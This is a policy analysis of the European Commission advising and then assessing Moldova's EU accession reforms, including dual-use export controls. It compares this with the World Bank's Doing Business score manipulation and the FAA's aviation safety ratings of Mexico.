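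Moldova has changed its law, but there is much less evidence about enforcement. The project's list of achievements does not mention Moldovan officials refusing a licence, stopping a shipment or prosecuting an exporter. It goes further for Morocco, stating that the country has completed its legal framework and "implements it", but does not explain how. Moldova scores just behind Bulgaria in the Peddling Peril Index, but the index relies mostly on public documents, so the score does not establish how well Moldova enforces its law.

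An evaluator could test the new law by sending the licensing office a fictitious application modelled on the jig grinder case. The test would show whether an official was willing to delay a sale a local company wanted to make.

Licensing statistics would be of limited help in judging how strict officials are. The Council points out that companies usually know which sales the authorities would refuse and do not apply for them, so few refusals do not necessarily mean that officials are lenient. A Moldovan office that refused nothing for a year might have well-informed exporters, or it might approve any application it received.

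Moldova's absence from the list of states aligned on arms exports does not prove that its controls are weak either. By 2012 Albania and Serbia had both adopted the EU's arms-export criteria in national law without formally notifying the EU. But a government can change the criteria when it copies them. Serbia's 2005 decree removed the reference to EU arms embargoes and added the interests of its own army as something to protect. It also exempted lawful measures against terrorism and crime from the definition of internal repression. An evaluator who only checked whether Serbia had the criteria in national law would have missed these changes.

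### Results outside the candidate countries

After about ten years of EU work, Michel and Lehofer judged the results of American and European export-control aid "rather mixed", given how much the donors had spent. Some countries had built or strengthened their controls, but others that had received regular help since the first phases were still considering whether to have a system at all. Michel and Lehofer write that the need to adopt EU law was a strong incentive for candidates, but that elsewhere it was hard to tell why some countries succeeded and others did not.

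This verdict comes from people close to the programme. Their book grew out of a meeting that P2P and the University of Liège organised, and the university belonged to the consortium delivering the aid. They had little reason to understate its success. But they judged whether countries had developed or strengthened a control system, which is an easier test than how well the system works.

One cause of the poor results was what the book calls outreach fatigue. The same few officials in each country attended seminars from competing donors, sometimes on the same subjects, which took them away from their desks. Some governments lacked the will to cooperate. In other countries, agencies did not trust one another enough to share information.

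Even so, some governments have changed their laws without any prospect of joining the EU. The EU Global Threats programme's *Project 089*, which covers the Gulf states, Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon, reports that some of these partners adopted control lists aligned with the EU's and amended their legislation on the project's advice. If so, legal reform does not depend on the prospect of membership. But these states may have had other reasons to act, such as access to advanced technology. The project is also reporting on its own success and does not name the countries.

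Caponetti compared Kazakhstan, whose 2016 agreement with the EU contains the clause on weapons of mass destruction, with Jordan, whose 2002 agreement does not, to see whether a formal commitment improves results. Kazakhstan had got slightly further because it had set up a centre for identifying controlled goods. Otherwise the results were very similar, and she concluded that the clause made no apparent difference. The evidence is weak because the Kazakh clause was still new and the two countries had different starting points. Kazakhstan already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while Jordan belonged to none of the supplier groups.

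A comparison of many countries could better separate the effects of aid from those of the prospect of EU membership. Political scientists, including Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth in *Complying by Denying* (2011), have studied why states in general develop export controls. A comparative study of EU aid would have to account for differences in wealth, industry and ties to Russia, and measure what officials do as well as which laws their governments pass.

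In the Liège volume, A. H. van der Meer and Wolfgang Lehofer recommend that when a country makes very little progress on export controls, the EU consider linking its other financial aid to that progress. They also want fewer seminars and more experts who stay in partner countries for longer. Longer postings would help a ministry that lacks skills. If a government has had years of training and still does not want the controls, conditions on other aid would put pressure on it.

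## The European Commission as funder, adviser and judge of candidates

Since 2025 the EU has tied much of its aid to Moldova to reform in general, much as van der Meer and Lehofer recommended for export controls. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Growth Plan for Moldova is worth almost €1.9 billion from 2025 to 2027, and the country must carry out agreed reforms to use it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether each reform is finished. It also sends experts to help Moldovan ministries with their reforms, and each autumn it publishes a report on how ready the country is for membership.

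### Moldova's route towards membership

Negotiations begin with screening, in which officials from the Commission and the candidate compare national law with the acquis. Moldova finished screening in September 2025, and the Commission judged it ready for talks on all six clusters of subjects, as Ziarul de Gardă reported in *R. Moldova a înregistrat progrese în procesul de aderare la UE* (2026). But only the member states can formally open a cluster, and they must agree unanimously. They had opened four with Moldova by 4 November 2026, when the Commission adopted its *2026 Enlargement Package*, its yearly reports on all the candidates.

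Part of the delay probably had little to do with Moldova, because the EU had been handling its negotiations together with Ukraine's. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, some people took a speech by the Commission's president in June as preparation for separating the two. Officials began technical talks before the formal openings, on three clusters in December 2025 and on the rest in March 2026, according to the EU-Moldova Parliamentary Association Committee's *Final statement* (2026).

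| Step | Moldova's case | Who helps or pays | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Finished in September 2025 | The Commission organises the meetings | The Commission |
| Aid programme | Grants from the EU's neighbourhood funds | The Commission | The Commission, with a committee of member states |
| Expert mission | Sanctions, April 2026 | The Commission, using outside experts | Nobody |
| Peer review | Whenever the Commission starts one | The Commission | Outside experts, who report to the Commission |
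| Payment for reforms | €189 million in March 2026 | The Commission | The Commission |
| Annual report | 4 November 2026 | Nobody | The Commission |
| Interim benchmarks on courts and policing | With the member states in November 2026 | Nobody | The Commission first, then all 27 member states |
| Accession treaty | Moldova hopes to join in 2030 | Nobody | Every member state and the European Parliament |

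A candidate in the Western Balkans would get most of its grants from IPA, the EU's main fund for candidates since 2007. The government proposes projects that fit the Commission's priorities, the Commission draws up a programme, and a committee of member states gives its opinion. The Commission then signs the contracts or lets the candidate's own agencies manage them. Moldova does not qualify for IPA, which covers only the Western Balkans and Turkey, but the procedure for its EU grants is similar.

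The Commission uses its annual report both to judge the candidate and to plan this aid. Adrienn Kiraly, a Commission director, said in Moldpres' *Adrienn Kiraly* that the report assesses Moldova's current situation and highlights where it needs technical, legislative or financial support. Her job combines the two roles, since she is the director for "Neighbourhood East and Institution Building", and institution building is the Commission's term for twinning and TAIEX, its instrument for short expert visits and workshops.

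### Advice and assessment through TAIEX

The European Commission organised 480 TAIEX events for countries in the enlargement process in 2023, according to its *TAIEX & Twinning Highlights*. Most TAIEX experts are serving officials from member states. That November, for example, officials from Estonia, Lithuania and Germany met Georgia's revenue service to discuss how to spot sanctions evasion without holding up ordinary trade. Customs officers need the same skill to stop a jig grinder from being shipped to a false buyer.

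In the same year, the Commission used TAIEX for 37 peer reviews. The reviewers examine one field, such as state aid or organised crime, and assess its laws, how well its institutions perform and how far reform has gone. The Commission describes the results as valuable information on the candidates' progress.

A candidate should be able to tell a workshop from a peer review, because a ministry can request a workshop, while the Commission initiates peer reviews. But both bring in officials from member states through the same Commission office, and the 2023 account does not mention any rule to stop an expert from advising a ministry one year and reviewing it the next. A customs manager who admits in a workshop that nobody checks end-users might reasonably expect the reviewers to hear about it.

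All screening meetings also run through TAIEX. The last round to finish in 2023 took 167 meetings with Albania and North Macedonia, and more than 1,000 experts from the Commission and over 2,000 from the two countries attended. This overlap is a limited concern because TAIEX arranges the meetings, while the Commission's specialists in each field examine the candidates. Screening also mostly compares texts and takes place at the start of the process, before the Commission has given much advice that it might want to defend.

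### Dual-use controls in the negotiations

Export controls on dual-use goods belong to chapter 30, on external relations. In Radio Moldova's *EU accession*, a foreign ministry official said the criteria for this chapter require Moldova to align its legal framework with the EU's regulations on dual-use exports and foreign investment screening, and to give the Commission a plan for adjusting its international agreements. The Government of Moldova's paper on the chapter tracks Moldova's progress on twelve EU acts, including the dual-use regulation. It marks each act green if Moldova has adopted it fully, yellow if partly, and white if not at all.

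These criteria cover only the laws, so an export law could be marked green on the government's chart before officials in Chișinău had refused any licences.

The Commission also has a stake in the result. Its Partner-to-Partner programme lists the update of Moldova's dual-use law among its achievements, and the Commission will now judge whether Moldovan law matches the EU's. The self-review threat is fairly small at this stage, because any trade lawyer in a member state can compare the two texts and find a missing clause. It would be larger if the Commission were judging enforcement. Judging whether licensing officers ask the right questions depends much more on the assessor's impressions, and an assessor who had paid for the officers' training might want to believe it worked.

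The Commission already looks at enforcement when it judges the courts. According to PRO TV Chișinău's *Republica Moldova a făcut progrese în drumul spre UE* (2026), the Commission's 2026 report recognised that Moldovan prosecutors had opened more corruption cases, but asked them to open more investigations on their own initiative and secure more final convictions, including of senior figures. The Commission could ask similar questions about export controls, such as how many suspect shipments customs officers opened and whether a court had ever convicted an exporter. But export controls are a much smaller subject in the negotiations. PRO TV's account of the report covers poverty, roaming charges and waste management but doesn't mention export controls.

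### A mission in April and a rating in November

The Commission both advised and rated Moldova on sanctions in 2026. EU sanctions are closely related to export controls because they ban the sale of dual-use goods to Russia. According to EU4Moldova's *Moldova strengthens sanctions implementation mechanism with EU Support* (2026), the Commission held a TAIEX mission on applying the sanctions in Chișinău from 14 to 16 April, attended by about 35 people from the State Chancellery, ministries and other bodies. Less than seven months later, the Commission published its rating for chapter 31, which covers foreign and security policy, including sanctions. It found a "good level of preparation" and "very good progress".

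Moldova still had much left to do. On 24 November its government confirmed that it would have a plan by the end of January 2027 for fully adopting the sanctions on Russia and Belarus, which it called the EU's two most complex sanctions regimes (Kyiv Independent, *Moldova to bring its Russia, Belarus sanctions in line with EU*, 2026). The EU changes its lists more than once a month, and in October it added 1,600 entries at once. A small administration could quickly fall behind even if it wanted to apply every entry.

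This does not show that the Commission was lenient. The chapter covers all of foreign policy, and a country can make very good progress in a year without completing it. The Commission also has little to be defensive about in a three-day mission. It gave Ukraine the same two ratings, although it expects Moldova, but not Ukraine, to complete the chapter by the end of 2027.

Serbia is better evidence that the Commission can criticise a country it supports. Serbia has received IPA money since the fund began, but the Commission's 2026 report drew attention to how rarely Serbian foreign policy matches the EU's and found no progress in the country's negotiations, according to Babel's *The European Commission published a report on EU enlargement* (2026). But Serbia's government openly chooses not to follow EU foreign policy, so the Commission can say so without admitting that any of its own advice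 was bad. A better test is whether the Commission ever reports that a ministry is performing badly after following advice from the Commission's experts.

### SIGMA

For public administration, the Commission relies partly on SIGMA, a joint initiative of the EU and the OECD. SIGMA helps candidates reform their civil services, budgets and procurement. It also publishes principles of good administration and assesses the same candidates against them. The Commission uses its findings in the enlargement reports.

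SIGMA's staff work for the OECD, so they are further from the enlargement negotiations than Commission officials. But the EU provides most of its money, so SIGMA is in a similar position to the University of Georgia centre that rated countries for EXBS. SIGMA is easier to check in one respect, because it publishes its principles, its method and each country's scores. An outsider who thinks SIGMA scored a ministry it advised too generously can at least see which indicator to dispute.

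It also helps if the adviser knows the scoring system. A finance ministry that asks SIGMA how to improve its audits gets advice that fits the later test, which leads to better audits if the test is good. If the test is poor, the ministry may learn to produce the documents that earn points, and SIGMA would find this hard to notice because it designed the indicators.

### What the older aid achieved

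IPA mostly pays for projects. If a candidate's justice ministry completes its training courses, the contractor gets paid, whether or not judges become more independent. The EU set aside €11.7 billion for the fund's second phase, from 2014 to 2020. A 2017 review came too early to assess lasting results, since the phase was only about half over.

The European Court of Auditors examined part of this period in *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022). It found that EU aid helped with technical matters, such as drafting laws and making courts more efficient, but had little overall impact on fundamental reform. The auditors saw a lack of political will in the region as a key reason. They also found that the EU had rarely used its power to suspend aid when a government disregarded basic principles of democracy and the rule of law.

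This pattern is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted. Governments accepted help that made their courts faster, which required little sacrifice, and resisted changes that might have put their own allies on trial. A lack of capacity alone does not explain this as well, because by 2020 the region had been receiving EU aid for about two decades. An Open Society study in April 2026 also concluded that IPA gave governments weak incentives.

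The prospect of membership was supposed to be the main incentive, but it was remote for most of this period. No country has joined since Croatia in 2013. A minister who expected to leave office long before accession had little reason to confront the judges to achieve it. Aid paid to the government soon after each reform might have influenced that minister more.

### Payment after reform

The EU ties money to reforms in its new facilities for Ukraine, the Western Balkans and Moldova. Each government agrees with the Commission on a list of reforms, divided into steps that each have a deadline and a sum of money attached. When Moldova, for example, reports that it has completed a set of steps, Commission officials check the evidence and release the money for those they accept. They can withhold the money for an unfinished step, and Moldova loses that money if it does not catch up in time.

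In March 2026 Moldova received its second Growth Plan instalment, of €189 million, after completing 24 steps, according to the EU-Moldova Parliamentary Association Committee. That is almost €8 million a step on average, more than the whole three-year budget of the Partner-to-Partner programme's main global project. Most of the Growth Plan is cheap loans, so it is worth less than its headline value, but a finance minister still has a much stronger reason to press a slow ministry to finish a reform than to attend a seminar.

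By June 2026 Moldova had received €504 million and could earn another €523 million that year. The European Parliamentary Research Service says it had completed 93 per cent of the required reforms. That figure presumably counts only the reforms due by then, since the payments came to little more than a quarter of the plan's total. Some of the money was an advance, which the facility allows before any reform is complete.

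Such a high completion rate has several possible explanations. Moldova's government wants to join the EU and may have worked hard. It may also have negotiated steps it knew it could manage, as twinning partners did when they began promising less. Or the Commission may have been generous in deciding what counted as complete. More than one of these explanations could be true, and only an outside check of the individual steps could show how much each contributed.

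Clear steps are easier to certify fairly. If a step requires parliament to pass a law on dual-use exports, a Commission official can check whether the law is in the official gazette and has little room to be lenient. If the step requires "effective" controls, the official has to decide what that means. The Commission can therefore reduce its own discretion by paying for laws, but a government can pass a law without changing how its officials behave. The auditors made a related complaint in 2023 about the EU's recovery fund for its own members, which uses the same model. They found that its milestones and targets tracked progress in carrying out the plans better than they tracked what the spending achieved.

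The 2026 enlargement report gives some reason to think this has happened in Moldova. According to PRO TV, the Commission warned that passing laws is not enough if nobody applies them effectively. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, called for "a stronger focus on implementation and enforcement" in the next stage (Ernst, 2026, *EC says Moldova can close accession negotiations by early 2028*). A country can complete 93 per cent of its steps and still need that advice if many of the steps are laws, plans and new offices.

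The Commission has its own reasons to accept a step when its completion is doubtful. It helped to choose the steps, and a refusal would suggest that the plan was failing and withhold money from a government that the EU wants to succeed while Russia is trying to destabilise the country. In its account of 2023, the Commission announced that TAIEX would support the design and implementation of the Western Balkans plan and the reform agendas to follow. In those countries, experts paid by the Commission may therefore help a ministry to write a step and then to complete it, before the Commission certifies that it is complete.

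Certifying a payment can also affect later judgements. If the Commission pays Moldova in March for a finished reform of its prosecution service, it can't easily report in November that the reform is unfinished. It could say that Moldova had completed the agreed step without solving the problem, and that might well be true, but readers would then ask why the Commission had paid for that step. An assessor who had never paid for the reform would not face that question.

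This will matter most in 2027, the last year of the Growth Plan. Even if Moldova earned everything available in 2026, about €870 million would remain for that year. Moldova also hopes to provisionally close at least 25 negotiating chapters in 2027, nine of them in the first half, according to Deschide.md's *Decizie importantă la Bruxelles pentru R. Moldova. Ce urmează pentru aderare?*. Montenegro, which began negotiating in 2012, had closed 21 by November 2026. Commission officials will have to judge many reforms in a short time, and a refusal in either process could disrupt the other's timetable.

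The Commission does sometimes refuse to pay in full. In July 2025 it found that Ukraine had met only 13 of the 16 conditions for one payment, and proposed to pay about €3 billion instead of roughly €4.5 billion. One of the missing reforms concerned appointments to the anti-corruption court. Ukraine was at war and badly needed the money, so this is good evidence that the Commission does not approve everything a friendly government submits. The member states have to approve each of Ukraine's regular payments on the Commission's proposal, whereas the Commission decides on Moldova's itself.

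### Checks on the Commission's judgement

The member states' vote is the strongest check on the Commission, which cannot admit a country itself. In November 2026 the Commission sent member states a positive assessment of Moldova's interim benchmarks on justice, corruption and policing. Deschide.md reports that national officials would examine it in a working group and that all 27 governments had to agree before Moldova could move to the next stage. Member states must make many more such decisions before the accession treaty, which each of them must also ratify.

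However, governments often vote for reasons that have little to do with how well a candidate's institutions work. Albania and North Macedonia finished screening within two weeks of each other in late 2023. Babel reports that three years later Albania had opened every cluster and provisionally closed four chapters, while North Macedonia was still waiting because it had not added Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution. Bulgaria had insisted on that change. A member state can therefore block a candidate the Commission has approved without anyone having checked the Commission's work on, say, customs.

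Most governments also depend on the Commission for much of what they know about candidates. A large member state has an embassy in Chișinău and may have officials working there on twinning projects, but a small one may have nobody who could contradict the Commission on the quality of Moldovan export licensing. The vote works best as a check in fields that at least one government cares about enough to investigate itself.

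Outside experts help in those narrower fields. An Estonian customs officer on a peer review, for example, does not work for the Commission and has no obvious reason to protect its reputation. But the Commission still decides which fields to review and what to do with the findings, so reviewers can correct a mistaken judgement only in a field the Commission has asked them to review.

The Court of Auditors is more independent, since it chooses its own subjects and publishes what it finds. But it audits EU spending, and usually reports after the money is spent. Its 2022 report on the Western Balkans came out more than a year after the period it covered. The auditors could find that a certified step in Moldova was incomplete, but by then the Commission might already have used the same evidence to recommend closing a chapter.

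The European Parliament also comments on the Commission's reports and must consent before a country joins. Its resolution on the *2025 Commission report on Moldova* (2026) dates from 8 July 2026, eight months after the report came out and four months before the next one. That is too late to affect most of the year's decisions on payments and negotiations, but members can raise doubts that the Commission has to consider in its next report.

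Some EU bodies try to separate the roles by stating that they are separate. The European Medicines Agency, which works with candidates' medicines regulators, states that its survey of aid does not prejudice the accession assessment. This promise may encourage a regulator to admit that it has too few inspectors. But it works only as far as the regulator trusts it, because the people who read the survey cannot forget the answers when they are later asked for their opinion of the country.

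### Arguments for and against combining the roles

The main advantage of combining these roles is that the Commission knows a lot about each candidate. Its staff in Chișinău, the experts it sends and the officials who check reform payments all see different parts of the Moldovan administration. A separate assessor would have to collect much of this information again, adding work for ministries that are already short of staff. The 2026 report identifies vacancies in the Moldovan courts as one cause of slow cases, and a second set of questionnaires would take up more of the judges' time.

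Candidates also get more consistent advice. The Commission proposes most EU law and checks whether members apply it, so its experts can usually tell a ministry what will satisfy the assessors. Croatia benefited because its EU advisers knew what was likely to be in the next dual-use regulation. If a separate agency gave the advice, a government might spend two years building a licensing system and then learn that the assessor read the rules differently. The Commission can also direct aid to the weaknesses it finds, as Kiraly described.

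However, officials may hide their worst problems from an adviser who works for the Commission, since it also assesses them, as they might from a twinning adviser whose government has a vote on accession. Both the Commission's advice and its assessment would then be worse, and it might not realise that anything was missing. A separate adviser who kept these conversations confidential would probably hear more, but the Commission would have to find the problems on its own.

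Combining these roles also makes mistakes harder to detect. Even acting in good faith, the Commission may misjudge what a ministry needs and then fund the wrong project, certify the wrong reform and measure progress by the same mistaken standard. SIGMA and the peer reviewers could notice the error, but the Commission pays for both, and they often work from standards it helped to write.

Few studies compare the Commission's ratings with independent ones in both the fields where it gave a lot of help and those where it gave little, so it is hard to say how often the Commission judges its own work too leniently. If it does, its ratings should exceed the independent ones by more in the fields it helped most. However, such a gap could also appear if aid produced real improvements that outsiders were slow to notice.

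Even if another body gave the advice, the assessor would face political pressure to be lenient. EU leaders have called enlargement a "geostrategic investment", and a diplomat told Babel that it was moving faster than at any time in the past 15 years. An assessor with no past advice to defend would still know that these leaders wanted good news about Moldova. To resist that pressure, it would also need secure funding, a fixed term and the right to publish its findings.

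## Doing Business and aviation safety ratings: scoring countries while coaching them

There is little evidence on whether the European Commission judges candidates more leniently in the fields where it has advised them. There is more evidence about two assessors outside export controls. The World Bank ranked countries on their business regulations while selling some of them advice on how to improve, and in 2021 a law firm searched the Bank's emails to find out why certain scores had changed. That year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico's aviation authority, then helped it regain its rating.

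### How the World Bank produced its ranking

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, published its first Doing Business report in 2003 and its last in 2019. By then the report ranked 190 countries. According to the Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), about 60 staff and consultants handled some 490,000 data points a year. These fed into 41 indicators on ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes.

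Most of the data came from the team's questionnaires to local lawyers, accountants and other professionals, who estimated how much time and money a hypothetical firm would spend if it obeyed every rule. Six academics reviewed the method for the Bank and objected that real firms often ignore such rules (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021, *Doing Business*). A country could therefore rise in the rankings by changing a law that made little difference to most of its businesses.

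The panel also found that the team often relied on only one or two experts for a topic in a given country, although the average was about seven. Staff had plenty of room for judgement because they discussed the answers with the experts and took comments from governments and Bank managers, rather than simply averaging the answers. Small judgements could greatly affect a country's ranking because many countries had similar scores, and in one case less than a point made a difference of seven places.

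The panel cites a draft evaluation that counted 681 projects, worth $15.5 billion in lending, in which the Bank itself used Doing Business to justify a loan, set its goals or measure its progress.

### Paid advice on the same indicators

The Bank also sells consulting, called Reimbursable Advisory Services, to middle-income and richer countries. Some of the consulting contracts were meant to improve the conditions that Doing Business measured. China and Saudi Arabia were among the buyers.

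For a time, Doing Business staff helped deliver this kind of advice. The Bank barred them from scoring a country on the indicators they had advised it about, but several told investigators that these conflicts of interest were impossible to avoid. The Bank later stopped them from giving the advice. Its other consultants continued to give it, and some lobbied the Doing Business team to credit their clients for reforms.

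The fees were only part of the problem, because a client's rise in the ranking also advertised the Bank's advice. Even an adviser who earned nothing from the contract had a reason to hope the client would rise. The self-review threat described at the start therefore applied to the Bank as a whole.

### The altered scores

The law firm WilmerHale investigated changes to four countries' data. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found that the changes resulted from different pressures.

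By October 2017, the Doing Business team had finished the 2018 edition, with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had been complaining for months that the ranking ignored their reforms. The World Bank was then asking its member governments for more capital, and its leaders expected China to play a key part in the negotiations.

A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team's leaders to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th place. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. The team's leaders also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but that would have raised other countries' scores too.

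A small group then looked for data points that were reasonably open to question and that would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report if changed. One concerned a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. This and two other changes raised China's score by nearly a point. The report came out on 31 October with China again in 78th place.

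Machen and colleagues attributed these changes to pressure from Kim's aides and from Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov. They found no proof that Kim ordered any improper change, and Djankov denied helping revise the report. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed with the findings, according to AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021). The fund's board reviewed the matter that October and kept her in the job.

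Paid advice does not explain what happened to China's score, because the Bank's leaders arranged the advisory projects on China's Doing Business results only after the 2018 edition. China had influence because it was a large shareholder, and it would have had that influence even if the Bank had never sold consulting.

Money is a more likely factor in the Saudi case. In August 2019 the draft list of most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department that produced the report, sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms. After the employee reported that Jordan's data were correct, the team looked for ways to raise Saudi Arabia instead. It added a point for the treatment of debts and shortened the estimated time for complying with a new tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team also changed its data, but this did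 not affect its rank.

The investigators thought a senior staff member had probably wanted to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including its large advisory contracts. They also noted that Djankov had predicted in a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019 that the Bank's advice would improve the country's results, and that officials were discussing whether it would host a club for reforming countries. Djankov instead said that two of the Bank's regional officials had thought the report would not be credible with a country in as much trouble as Jordan at the top, but both denied suggesting Jordan's removal. The investigators' findings are reasonable circumstantial evidence that paid advice affected a score, but they cannot separate the effect of the fees from that of the prediction or of Saudi Arabia's general influence in the Bank.

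Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the local experts, and the team left out three of the country's reforms although its own check had confirmed most of the data. Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points, and it dropped off the list of most improved countries. Djankov maintained that this was the right decision, and staff did tell the panel about governments telling experts how to answer. But the team had no written rule for when it could disregard a reform, so the decision depended on how much one manager trusted the government.

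### Why the internal checks failed

The Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had come under pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done so. They did not report it at the time because they feared retaliation. The same eight came forward in June 2020, after Djankov had left.

The team's review process required a topic leader, a data reviewer and a data manager to each approve the data, after which the draft went to managers across the Bank for comment. In the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, staff made 112 changes after that last stage. Nine of these changes had no properly documented reason, and these were the irregularities that staff later reported.

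Five of the nine had gone through all three layers of the team's own review, so adding reviewers would not have helped much. They would have worked for the same managers and had the same reasons to be afraid.

### The end of Doing Business

Alfaro and colleagues called the advisory contracts an "apparent conflict of interest". They wanted the Bank to stop selling advice on Doing Business scores, to separate the staff and managers who worked with governments from those who scored them, and to give country managers no part in approving the report. The panel also recommended dropping the overall ranking, publishing experts' anonymised answers, and appointing an outside board to reproduce the results each year before publication.

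The panel finished its report on 1 September 2021, two weeks before the law firm finished its own. The panel complained that the Bank had still not disclosed who had asked for the changes or why, which made it hard to tell whether new rules would prevent similar changes.

The Bank ended Doing Business on 16 September, four days before it released the panel's findings. This went further than the panel, which had wanted a major overhaul of the report. In explaining the decision, the World Bank (2021) said that trust in its research was vital and referred to the irregularities, the ethical questions they raised, and the reviews and audits that followed. The statement does not mention advisory services.

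### What Business Ready separates

The replacement, Business Ready, gives each country scores by topic and no overall score. In May 2023 the Bank had not yet decided whether to produce one, according to the World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023). The Bank now sorts countries into five equal groups on each topic. Governments no longer have a single rank to defend, but one just below the line between two groups still has a reason to press for another point.

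The World Bank says that all the detailed data are public and that anyone can reproduce the results with tools on its website. Governments may fill in the questionnaires, but the team uses their answers only as a check. If a government's answers differ from those of the private experts, the experts may revise or keep theirs. The project keeps written procedures and a record of data changes, and its team includes ethics staff. The panel had also wanted an outside board to help the Bank regain trust and to make sure it carried out the other recommendations.

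The panel had also asked for many more experts, but Business Ready normally consults three to five for each questionnaire, fewer than the old average of seven. It partly makes up for this by surveying between 150 and over 1,000 firms in each country about their actual experience. A government would find it much harder to influence several hundred firms than a few experts.

Governments can still pay for some of this work through Reimbursable Advisory Services, which can fund a sister project that uses the same method to compare cities or regions within a country. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) places both projects in one department. Their managers can lend each other staff and move money between the two teams, and each team checks its data against the other's. The government helps choose the topics and cities for a subnational study, and the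 Bank's country office is among those that must clear the report.

This conflict is milder than the one in Doing Business, because the client is paying for a measurement of its own regions, not for coaching on a world ranking. The manual also has a chapter on ethics and undue pressure. But a study meant to prompt reforms, built on the same questions as the global report, also helps the client prepare for that report. The separation is looser than the strict division of staff and managers that the panel recommended for Doing Business.

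### The FAA's two categories

The FAA has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. Its inspectors examine whether a government meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, in supervising the airlines it licenses, but they do not rate the airlines themselves. They look at the country's aviation law, the training of the country's own inspectors and whether the authority follows up on the safety problems it finds.

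An authority is in Category 1 if it meets the standards and in Category 2 if it falls short, whether because a law is missing or because it has too few qualified inspectors. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot use their own flight numbers to sell seats on those airlines' flights.

On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2, after a reassessment that began the previous October. The downgrade barred Mexican airlines from opening new US routes while travel was recovering from the pandemic. In the same announcement, the FAA offered Mexico expertise and resources to fix the problems it had found.

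The FAA then sent specialists to Mexico under technical assistance agreements, while Mexico changed its aviation law and worked on the deficiencies. Mexican officials predicted more than once that the country would soon regain the higher rating. The FAA restored it on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. Mexico had also lost the rating in July 2010, but recovered it that time in only about four months.

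### What made the aviation rating credible

The FAA was judging a system it had helped to repair, as the World Bank did with its clients. Its verdict was easier to believe because ICAO sets and publishes the standard, so the FAA could not quietly redefine success to suit its own advice. Mexico also had to go through a formal reassessment, and the FAA did not raise the rating simply because it had delivered the training.

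The downgrades are stronger evidence. The FAA has downgraded Mexico twice, even though it is a neighbour and one of the largest markets for flights from the United States. The 2021 downgrade hurt American airlines that had been selling seats on Mexican flights. But American airlines could still add flights to Mexico, while their Mexican rivals could not add flights to the United States, so not all the commercial pressure favoured leniency.

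The FAA downgraded Mexico before helping it, which shows that it could be strict with a country it had not yet advised, but not that it would be equally strict about its own advice. It then withheld the rating for nearly 28 months, a long time for a country it was helping, and this is some evidence that its approval was not automatic. A better test would be a case in which the FAA finished a programme of assistance, reassessed the country and failed it.

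The FAA also has a reason to be careful that the World Bank lacked. Airlines from the countries it rates fly over American cities, and the public would blame the FAA if it approved a bad authority and one of that country's airliners crashed. An inflated Doing Business score did the Bank no harm until somebody discovered it. The FAA's incentive resembles that of Austria or Germany in the twinning projects, which lay next to the borders they were helping to guard.

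ICAO provides a partial outside check by auditing its member states' safety oversight with its own teams and publishing summary scores. A country that the FAA had passed too easily might score badly in ICAO's audit. But ICAO does not review the FAA's decisions, and it also gives technical assistance to the states it audits. The FAA publishes the category but not its inspectors' detailed findings, so an outsider can read the standard that Mexico had to meet but cannot use the rating to check how Mexico met it.

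### Five remedies compared

The World Bank's reviewers, the FAA's practice and the rules for financial auditors suggest five ways to keep assessors' interests from biasing their judgements.

| Remedy | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | An official's wish to defend her own advice | Orders from managers above both teams |
| Separate funding | Dependence on fees from the country under assessment | Pressure from shareholders and political leaders |
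| Outside assessor | Orders from the helper's management | The assessor's wish to keep the contract |
| Published findings | Changes that nobody has to explain | Generous judgements on doubtful points |
| Ban on auditing one's own work | Advising and judging the same client | The client's payment for the audit itself |

Using different staff to advise countries and to score them would have done little to prevent the change to China's score. The people who changed it were following instructions from above, not defending advice they had given. Separation would help more in a case like Saudi Arabia's, but only if it applied to managers too, because Djankov had promoted the Bank's advice in a speech and also had authority over the team that scored the results.

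Separate funding would have removed one suspected motive in the Saudi case, but it would not have affected the Chinese case, because China's money reached the Bank as capital rather than fees. Even an assessor that sells nothing can find it hard to mark down its largest members if it depends on members for its budget. Fixing the budget for several years would weaken this pressure, because no member could threaten to withhold its share just before a rating came out.

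An outside assessor does not take orders from the helper's president or chief executive, but the helper can still influence the result if it chooses the assessor and decides whether to renew its contract. The University of Georgia's centre may have been in this position when it assessed countries for the American export-control programme. Some of the Doing Business staff most afraid of retaliation were short-term consultants, who worried that the Bank would not renew their contracts.

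Publication works best when outsiders can see the evidence as well as the result. If the Bank had published each expert's answers in 2017, a researcher could have noticed that the experts disagreed about the Chinese law, but might well have accepted the team's final choice. The team had picked that data point because the change would be easy to defend. Somebody would have needed to see the earlier draft, which ranked China 85th, and ask what had happened in the following two weeks to catch the change. Business Ready's record of data changes is therefore useful, provided that someone outside the team can inspect it.

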